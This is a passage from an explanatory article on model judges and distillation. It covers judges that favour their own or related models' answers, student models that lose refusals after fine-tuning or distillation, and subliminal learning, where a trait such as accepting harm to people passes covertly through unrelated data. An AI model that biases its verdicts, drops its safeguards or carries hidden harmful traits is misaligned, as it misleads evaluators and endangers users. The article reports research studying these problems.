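| Weighted correction | ±3.0 | ±2.6 |
| Expert labels needed for the same precision as the weighted correction | About 1,000 | About 490 |

For the stronger model, the basic correction is worse than ignoring the judge. The weighted version is λ times the corrected estimate plus 1 − λ times the experts' average. The best λ is the covariance of the experts' and judge's scores divided by (1 + n/N) times the variance of the judge's scores. It is 0.78 for the student and 0.43 for the stronger model. With the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from the experts' labels alone.

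Dorner and colleagues prove that the saving has a limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, its verdicts can at most double the value of the expert labels. An evaluator who would need 800 labels without the judge will still need at least 400 with it, however many verdicts the judge produces. The proof makes these assumptions:

- Each answer is either right or wrong, and the expert labels are true.
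- The evaluator picks the answers for labelling at random, not by looking for difficult ones.
- The estimate has to be correct on average for any pattern of judge errors, and it uses only the scores, not the content of the questions.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

The first part of the proof uses the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no method meeting these conditions can beat the weighted correction. That correction multiplies the value of the labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts'.

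The second part shows that ρ² is at most one half. Let b be the share of the model's answers that are right, and let r be the probability that an answer is right given the judge's verdict on it. Someone who knew only the verdict could do no better than predict r, which leaves an average squared error of E[r(1 − r)]. The variance of the true scores is b(1 − b), so

ρ² = 1 − E[r(1 − r)] / (b(1 − b))

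Now suppose this person labels each answer "right" with probability r. The label matches the truth with probability r² + (1 − r)², which equals 1 − 2r(1 − r). Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge is no more accurate than the model, this averages at most b. It follows that E[r(1 − r)] is at least (1 − b)/2, and therefore

ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b) ≤ 1/2

The labels are then worth at most 2b times as much, or 1.8 times for a model that is right 90% of the time.

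If a model gets 10 out of 100 answers wrong, a judge with the same accuracy makes 10 mistakes when grading them. In the best case, the judge flags all 10 wrong answers, and its mistakes are 10 correct answers that it also flags. Half of the flagged answers are then correct, and only an expert can tell which half.

Actual savings are usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving for leading models judging one another on MMLU, and for GPT-4 judging six models on MT-Bench. The saving exceeded a factor of two only when the strongest judges graded Llama-2 7B, a much weaker model. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but the saving stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

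### When a weaker judge is still useful

Whether the limit applies depends on how the judge's accuracy at judging compares with the model's accuracy at answering, so a weaker model can avoid it where checking is easier than solving. If the judge makes ε times as many errors as the model, the largest possible factor rises to 2/ε. In the example, the judge erred on 10% of the student's answers and the student on 40% of the questions, so ε was 0.25 and the limit was 8, although the weighted correction reached only about 2.5. Given the *JudgeBench* results, mathematics is a promising area for weaker judges, but the judges of 2024 did poorly on coding.

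Training a model to judge can also help. On *JudgeBench*, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the company Skywork trained to score answers chose correctly in 62.3% of pairs, compared with 40.9% for the ordinary chat version. Part of the difference comes from the scoring rule. The Skywork model grades each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't change its choice, and random grades would score 50%.

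A verified reference makes judging easier because the judge can compare the response with a known answer. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with human references than GPT-4o did without them. References may also be a better use of experts' time when there are many models to test, because experts would have to grade each new model's answers, while a checked solution can be reused for every model. This works only for questions with a definite answer, such as the lease problem, and not for a request such as MT-Bench's travel blog post about Hawaii.

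## Judges that favour themselves and models trained on their output

The corrections for order, length and formatting don't account for where the compared answers came from. This matters more than usual for parity claims, because developers want the strongest model available both to write the training answers and to judge the result. The teacher, or another model from the same company, therefore often grades the student. Vicuna, for example, was trained on outputs from OpenAI's ChatGPT and judged by OpenAI's GPT-4.

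This can cause two biases, which can push a result in opposite directions. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good ones, which hurts a student when the judge compares the student's answers with its own. Preference leakage is a judge's tendency to favour students trained on text from the judge or a related model, which helps those students against rivals unrelated to the judge. For example, when GPT-4 compared Vicuna with Google's Bard, only Vicuna had been trained on an OpenAI model's outputs.

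### Early evidence of self-preference

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates three model judges gave six models with those people gave them. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher win rate. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded they had too little data to tell whether self-preference existed. A controlled test was difficult because they could not easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

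Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favour their own text because they can recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, two datasets that also contain human-written summaries. Each model was then given its own summary alongside another and prompted to pick either the better one or the one it had written. The researchers used "self" to mean only that the same model had produced the text, without implying that it had any notion of itself.

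Comparing two judges' verdicts can reveal a bias without human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's with probability 0.7, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's with probability 0.6. If the judges agreed about quality, these probabilities would add up to 1, but they add up to 1.3. In the experiment, the sums were also above 1.

Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Fine-tuning on 500 articles raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to over 90%, and the better a model recognised its summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers acknowledged that this correlation alone does not prove that recognition causes the preference. When they put false labels on the summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred the one labelled as their own on XSUM, with no clear effect on CNN/DailyMail. The verdicts were also noisy,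 since swapping the order of the two summaries reversed GPT-3.5's preference in 58% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

### Telling bias from better answers

If a judge is the best model in a comparison, it should prefer its own answers most of the time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, programming and multiple-choice questions with known answers to separate deserved preference from bias. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

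The researchers then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. On the mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because a strong model is seldom wrong. If a model is right in 95 of 100 pairs and chooses its own answer in all 95, as well as in about 4 of the 5 where it is wrong, then about 96% of the times it chooses its own answer, that answer will be right. In general, stronger models made fewer mistakes, but were more likely to prefer their own answer when it was wrong.

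The 86% still combines self-preference with poor judgment, because a model that failed a problem is likely to judge answers to it badly, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control for this. Whenever a judge's own answer was worse than its opponent's, they replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse and had the judge compare again. If the judge chooses its own bad answers 50% of the time and other models' bad answers 45% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

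They applied this control to four earlier studies, including the two above, with 37,448 comparisons in total. Only 10.4% of the self-preference that those methods measured exceeded the control. The results for individual judges vary widely:

| Judge and test | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Difference from the control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 |
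| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, XSUM summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |

On the datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used, GPT-4 was less likely to choose a worse summary if it had written it than if another model had. However, GPT-5, another OpenAI model, decided which summaries were worse. If GPT-5 favours GPT-4's writing, the GPT-4 summaries it judged worse may have been unusually poor, which would lower the rate at which GPT-4 chose them.

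The average of 10.4% is not very reassuring for parity claims, because the judge is usually a strong model, and the largest Llama and Qwen models still had a bias of about 20 points on MMLU, although each figure is based on fewer than 60 questions. The control can also hide a preference for related models, because a bias towards the judge's whole family cancels out if the replacement answer comes from a model in that family.

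Researchers disagree about what makes a judge more prone to self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used three outside models as the reference, found that the style of the answers and the judge's post-training data affect it. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Soumik, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found no strong correlation with a judge's capability, whereas Chen and colleagues found more harmful self-preference in stronger models. Chen and colleagues also found that long reasoning before the verdict reduced the bias. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped only sometimes and made Qwen models favour themselves more.

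### Measuring preference leakage

A student's answers can have the same style as the judge's, even though the judge didn't write them. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this affects the verdict. They had three teachers, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B, answer 30,000 prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. They started from the base models because the chat versions might already have learned from another model's text. This produced three versions of each student that differed only in their teacher.

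The three teachers also served as judges. Each compared the students in pairs on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i. The preference leakage score is

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [ (WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)) / AVG(i, j) + (WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)) / AVG(j, i) ]

where AVG(i, j) is the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j), the win rates that the two judges give to the same student.

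Suppose a student wins 60% of comparisons according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other judge. The average is 50%, and the teacher's figure is 10 points above it, or 20% of 50. If the other student also wins 60% according to its own teacher and 40% according to the other judge, it also gets 20%, so the score is 20%.

When there are no ties, the formula can be simplified. If the two judges give one student win rates of a and b, with an average of m, then

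PLS = (a − b) / (4m(1 − m))

For evenly matched students, the denominator is close to 1, so the score is roughly the gap in percentage points between the two judges' win rates for the same student. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. Each judge picked its own student as the winner, and the score is 18.4%.

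| Student | Teachers, also the judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% |
| Mistral-7B | LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% |

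The score depends on the difference between two judges, so it can't show which of them is biased. To find out, Li and colleagues had three people compare the students' answers to 100 of the AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the majority vote, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA 3.3.

### Relatives, mixed data and small students

The teacher and the judge can be different but related models. One may have been fine-tuned from the other or trained on its output, or both may belong to the same family, such as OpenAI's GPT models. Li and colleagues tested each relationship with Mistral students whose training data could be traced to GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash.

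| Relationship | Who taught and who judged | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did both | 23.6% |
| Inheritance | The judges' students taught new students, with the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Inheritance | The same, with different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar version | GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged | 8.9% |
| Same family, older version | GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro judged | 2.8% |

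Leakage was almost as strong when the training text came from a model trained on the judge's output rather than from the judge itself. Developers who train on a public dataset may not know that it was written by a model trained on GPT-4o's output. The low figure for older versions is harder to interpret, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro are weaker judges too, and noisier verdicts could also lower the score.

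Vicuna's teacher and judge were different generations of one family, which suggests a small effect. Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on real leaderboards by comparing the rankings of 41 models on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judges, and on Chatbot Arena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on Chatbot Arena. The difference is in the expected direction, but with three models it could easily have other causes.

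Mixing in other data reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. The researchers replaced between 30% and 90% of the teacher's examples with answers written by humans or by a variety of models. The score rose with the teacher's share of the data, and they found no share low enough to eliminate leakage.

Smaller students generally had higher scores. The average fell from 31.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 25.6% at 14 billion among students based on Qwen-3, and from 26.8% at 1 billion to 23.4% at 8 billion among those based on LLaMA-3. Li and colleagues suggest that small models learn mainly the features that recur in every answer, such as format. However, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5 scored higher than the 0.5-billion version. Rewording the judging prompt had a larger effect than model size, raising the Arena-Hard score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7%.

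### What the judges respond to

The judges could not recognise their students' answers. Li and colleagues asked them whether an answer came from a student of theirs, or which of two answers did, and they were right between 30% and 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But the answers did contain traces of the teacher, because BERT, a small text classifier, identified which of the three students had written an answer with 82.4% accuracy. A judge can therefore respond to features of its own writing without being able to identify their source.

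To find out which features mattered, the researchers had another model rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewriting removed stylistic features, to 9.8% when it removed formatting, and to 11.2% when it changed individual words and phrases. The reductions were smaller for LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini. Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions and higher on writing and programming, where several answers can be acceptable and the judge's preferences have more influence.

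None of this fully explains why GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 showed almost no leakage as a pair. LLaMA 3.3 may have little bias towards its students, as the human votes suggest. Its scores were also near zero when the other judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-4o had scores of 10% to 12% when paired with Claude, so it seems to favour its own students, and some of that bias should also have appeared when it was paired with LLaMA 3.3.

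Another possibility is that LLaMA 3.3 rates highly the same features of the GPT-4o students' answers as GPT-4o does. Two judges with the same bias agree, so the score is zero, just as it is for two impartial judges. Li and colleagues did not test this directly, which would require comparing both judges with many more human votes than the 100 questions provided. Without that comparison, a score near zero for a pair of judges is weak evidence that either is fair.

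### Training on a judge's verdicts

A student can also learn a judge's preferences from its verdicts, without copying its text. UltraFeedback, a dataset made for this purpose, contains four answers from different models to each of about 64,000 prompts, with scores from GPT-4. In October 2023, the company Hugging Face used it to train Zephyr, a chatbot based on Mistral-7B. Hugging Face first trained Zephyr on conversations written by ChatGPT. For the next stage, it paired the answer GPT-4 had scored highest for each prompt with one of the other three, chosen at random.

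They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues had introduced earlier that year. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Its parts are:

- x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the judge preferred, and y⁻ is the one it rejected.
- π is the probability that the student now gives to the whole answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy, saved before this stage, gives to it.
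- Each logarithm therefore measures how much more likely the student has become to write that answer since the stage began.
- β is a constant, often about 0.1. The smaller it is, the further the student has to move from the frozen copy to reduce the loss by the same amount.
- σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model that turns a difference between two ratings into the probability of a win.

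In effect, β log(π/π₀) is the student's rating of an answer, and training adjusts the student so that its ratings predict the judge's verdicts. At the start, π equals π₀, so both ratings are 0, the predicted chance that y⁺ wins is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log probability of y⁺ by 10 and lowers that of y⁻ by 10. With β = 0.1, the difference between the ratings is then 2, the predicted chance is 88% and the loss is 0.13. For answers of 200 tokens, the probability of each token has to change by only about 5% to produce this difference.

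The loss contains no separate term for quality, so the student learns to produce whatever GPT-4 prefers, whether that is correct answers or headings. DPO can also turn a judge's weak preference into a much stronger one in the student. Suppose a judge prefers the markdown version of an answer to an otherwise identical plain one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a rating difference of 1. To match this exactly with β = 0.1, the student has to raise its odds of writing the markdown version over the plain one by a factor of exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000. A student that used to write the plain version a thousand times as often would then nearly always write the markdown one. Real training usually stops well short of an exact fit, but it moves the student in this direction.

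GPT-4 scored Zephyr's training data and then graded Zephyr itself on MT-Bench, giving it 7.34 out of 10, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times its size. Chatbot Arena's human voters later ranked Llama 2 Chat 70B above Zephyr. Zephyr's developers acknowledged that GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it. Zephyr's high score may partly reflect real quality, since GPT-4's verdicts often agree with people's, but the MT-Bench score alone can't show how much.

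Li and colleagues measured the effect of training on a model's verdicts separately from the effect of training on its text. They first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between two responses to each prompt and trained on the choices with DPO. The average leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for imitation training. The gap is plausible because a verdict only shows which answer is better, whereas an answer of several hundred tokens shows the teacher's style throughout. But the score counts only preferences on which GPT-4o and Gemini differ. If both judges favour confident, thorough-looking answers, a student can learn to write them, gain equally with both judges, and still score zero.

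### Separate judges and calibration

The simplest remedy is to use a judge that is unrelated to either model in the comparison. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini doesn't help if the rival learned from Gemini. A developer also needs separate judges for training and testing. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) used separate judges for a system that ranks items, not for a chatbot. When tested with the second judge, a large ranking model trained on the first judge's verdicts scored 0.577 out of 1, and a smaller model trained on the large model's rankings scored 0.771. The researchers suggest that the large model had learned quirks of the first judge that the smaller one could not reproduce. They also caution that they separated the judges only within the experiment, not in the text the judges saw in pretraining. Companies rarely disclose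 their training data, so it is hard to establish that two models are unrelated.

If only a related judge is available, telling it to be impartial is not enough. Li and colleagues tested this on human-labelled comparisons involving student models such as Vicuna and Alpaca, measuring how much more often the judge's errors favoured the related model than its opponent. The difference was 17.8 points with the basic prompt, 18.3 with a warning against self-preference and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. The only method that reduced it substantially, to 7.3 points, was estimating the judge's bias on similar comparisons that the evaluator had set aside and adjusting the verdicts accordingly.

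### Panels of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed replacing a single judge with a panel of diverse models. If one of three judges raises a student's win rate by 20 points and the other two are fair, the average is about 7 points too high. Averaging reduces the bias in this way as long as the judges' errors differ. Soumik credits the paper with showing that diverse panels are more reliable, but also cites later work in which adding judges amplified some biases.

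*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine judges labelled 1,000 items with known answers, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. For nine judges this gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little, since n can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A majority vote cannot correct these errors, and unanimity makes them look certain. The judges were assigning labels, not comparing chatbots' answers, so the correlation may be different for pairwise verdicts.

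A judge might be more independent if it generates text differently from the model it scores. Most language models are autoregressive, which means they write one token at a time. Diffusion language models start with a block of noisy or masked text and refine many positions at once. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, November 2026) tested three models of each type. Each model answered 150 prompts, then scored all six models' answers from 1 to 10. The researchers predicted each judge's scores from the other judges' average scores, then estimated how far its actual scores differed from those predictions for its own answers and for answers from other models of its type.

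Five of the six judges favoured their own answers, and the effect was statistically significant for four of them. The average bonus was 0.38 points. The autoregressive Gemma 4 gave itself the largest bonus, 0.82 points. But the judges did not generally favour other models of their own type, autoregressive or diffusion. Across all six judges, the effect of type was −0.07 points and not statistically significant. DiffusionGemma scored other diffusion models 0.46 points lower than expected, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored other autoregressive models 0.21 points lower.

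With so few models, Casu and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of type from that of family. Their results give no reason to expect a diffusion judge to favour a diffusion student, but changing the type of judge did not remove self-preference. A panel can address self-preference by leaving out each judge's scores for its own answers and, where the training history is known, for its students' answers. Leaving out these scores would not correct a preference shared by all six judges, and the study could not detect one because it used the other judges' average as its reference.

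## What a student inherits of its teacher's safety

A student can match its teacher's accuracy and still help with requests the teacher would refuse. Published claims about students' safety seem to conflict. In the Berkeley study of imitation, Gudibande and colleagues found that students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers. But Anthropic argued in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that models built by illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the models they copy. Anthropic used "illicit distillation" to mean collecting a model's answers against its owner's terms, and accused three Chinese companies of doing this.

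### Why both claims can hold

The Berkeley students started from LLaMA, a base model that had not been trained to refuse requests. The researchers tested them on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead a model to write toxic continuations, and scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity classifier. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic text and decline questionable requests, and the students learned to decline in a similar way. The training loss is computed the same way for a refusal as for any other answer, so a student can learn to refuse if its training data contains refusals. GPT4All's developers removed refusals from their data before training.

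Anthropic's claim concerns different data. It reported that the three companies mainly collected answers on coding, reasoning and software tool use. Claude would refuse few such requests, so the answers probably contain few refusals for a student to learn from. Training on a teacher's text also cannot give a student the filters that run outside the teacher. Anthropic gave no safety measurements for the resulting models. Its argument applies equally to distillation that the teacher's owner permits.

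Developers now often start from a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, and further training can weaken those refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained two chat models for one pass through either Alpaca's examples or Dolly, a similar dataset written by people. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave an answer the worst score for harmfulness.

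| Model | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca | Before Dolly | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting figures differ because each dataset has its own system prompt. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models forget their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against it. Nearly every example shows the model complying, and nothing in the loss preserves its tendency to refuse.

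Adding examples of refusals to the fine-tuning data only partly restores safety. Mixing 250 of them into Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, the rate was 22.1%, still four times what it was before fine-tuning.

The format of the training data also affects the student's safety. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), distillation on harmless instructions generally made students less safe. For a Qwen student, the success rate of attacks from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose by 13.12 points when the training examples used the model's chat format and by 0.12 points when they did not. However, the chat format also produced larger gains in usefulness.

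### The safety of distilled reasoning models

DeepSeek included safety in a round of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), that round used a reward model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. The students learned only from R1's examples and had no documented safety training of their own.

*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's 70B student with its teacher and with Llama 3.3 70B, the chat model the student started from. One of the tests, AIR-Bench, has 5,694 prompts based on company policies and government regulations, and the others cover cybersecurity. A higher percentage means a safer result.

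| Test | Llama 3.3 70B | Student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
| Requests for help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing over several messages | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than its starting model on every test, although the difference on cyberattacks could be due to chance. It was safer than its teacher, R1, on the cyberattack test but less safe on AIR-Bench and the code interpreter test. A developer who compared the student only with R1 would therefore miss much of what distillation changed.

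Better reasoning can also make an unsafe answer more useful to an attacker. In the phishing test, a model judge graded social-engineering skill from 0 to 5. Llama averaged 1.61, the student 1.96 and R1 2.89.

The size of the safety loss varies widely between tests. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared all six of DeepSeek's students with their starting models. Average accuracy at identifying risky content fell only from 76.17% to 74.00%, and further safety training raised it to 83.12%. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared distilled models with matching chat models on HADES, a set of adversarial prompts, and reported a fall in the safety score from 80% to 20%.

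Kini and colleagues also tested toxicity, using prompts from the same collection as the Berkeley study. Fine-tuning chat models on reasoning traces raised their average toxicity score from 17.72% to 41.93%. When the system prompt prohibited toxic content, the score still rose from 13.46% to 40.89%. The Berkeley study's opposite result in 2023 is understandable, because its students started from a base model and trained on ChatGPT's conversations, while the 2026 students started from chat models already trained in how to respond to users.

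### Training a student on safe answers

Even deliberate attempts to pass on safety can fail. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained students on answers from OpenAI's o1-mini, aiming to make them more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. These prompts succeeded against the teacher 3.1% of the time. After training, their success rate rose from 5.7% to 8.3% against Qwen3-8B and from 12.5% to 13.9% against Llama-3-8B.

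A reasoning model may give a safe final answer after unsafe reasoning. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) trained DeepSeek's students on R1's safe responses, but the students still produced harmful answers. In some reasoning traces, R1 never recognised that the request was harmful. In others, it explained dangerous details before refusing or wavered over whether to help. Even mild wavering could make a student less safe, although safety classifiers had difficulty detecting it.

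A teacher can improve a student's safety if the training data show why a request is dangerous as well as how to refuse it. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) started with DeepSeek's 7B student, which gave harmful answers to 79.75% of HarmBench's requests. Training the student on stronger models' analyses of harmful requests, from DeepSeek-V3.2 or Qwen3-235B, reduced this rate much more than training it on its own analyses.

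### Subliminal learning

A developer can read training data for harmful answers and missing refusals, but a student may also acquire traits that no reader would find there. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

1. A system prompt instructs the teacher to love cats.
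2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
4. The student trains on the remaining numbers without seeing the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

Students trained on a teacher's outputs often named the teacher's favourite animal more than they had before training. Cloud and colleagues found this effect when teacher and student started from the same model, but not when their starting parameters differed. They also found that misaligned behaviour could pass from teacher to student through data unrelated to that behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cautions that the usual experiments cannot show whether a student acquires the teacher's preference for the animal or only the concept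 of it, because the teacher always likes the animal.

### Why a shared starting point matters

The explanation begins with a small change Δ to the shared starting parameters, which gives the teacher its trait. On any prompt, this shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is a matrix that describes how each output responds to each parameter. If training minimises half the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's first step is

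Δₛ = η Jᵀ J Δ

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · Δₛ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher's change Δ, whatever the prompt is about. If the teacher acquired the trait by a gradient step, a small enough step by the student will usually strengthen the trait too. If the models start from different parameters, the Jacobian J differs between them and the difference in their outputs no longer comes from Δ alone, so the guarantee does not hold.

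Suppose a teacher and a student both start from a model with two parameters, a and b, set to 0. The model's output on number prompts is a + 2b, and a higher a makes it more likely to choose owls as its favourite animal. The teacher is then changed to a = 1 and b = 0, so its number output is 1, and the student is trained to match that output. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, so the student reaches 1 at a = 0.2 and b = 0.4. It has gained a fifth of the teacher's preference for owls from numbers alone. If the student were a different model whose number output is −a + 2b, the same training would end at a = −0.2 and make it less likely to choose owls.

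The proof covers a single training step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the effect lasts through training. Their small networks had ten outputs for handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same parameters and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then classified real digits with 55% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

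The gradient for matching the extra outputs pointed slightly towards better digit classification in 78% of steps. When the researchers removed that component, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student still matched the extra outputs just as well. In the two-parameter example, removing it would hold *a* at 0 and let *b* rise to 0.5. The experiment shows that the overlap between the gradients caused the transfer in this network, but preventing transfer this way requires knowing which trait to remove.

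### How far the effect extends

In language models, subliminal learning can be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt.

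In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer when they trained all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found it between models with different starting parameters. For each combination, the table shows how many student runs ended with a higher probability of naming the target animal than every control run, and the median gain in those runs.

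| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting parameters and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

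A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. Part of the signal can lie simply in how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

Ordinary answers can also carry a trait from one model family to another. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept a risk of human harm in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. Both teachers answered the same science and mathematics questions, and Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers. They trained three smaller models, two from outside the Qwen family, on these answers and tested them on ManagerBench, where a model must choose between reaching an operational goal and avoiding harm to people.

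A Qwen2.5-7B student avoided harm in 58.7% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31.0% after learning from the other teacher. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 51.5% and 28.1%. Students of two Mistral teachers differed less, and in one case hardly at all. The students showed no consistent difference in how often they refused harmful requests, so a refusal test alone would not have revealed the change.

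Much of the signal was in about 2% of the tokens, at positions where the two teachers would have written different next tokens. These were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of the loss reduced the gap from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the gap. Later preference training made the students more cautious, but students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified Qwen teacher.

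### Benchmark knowledge and hidden triggers

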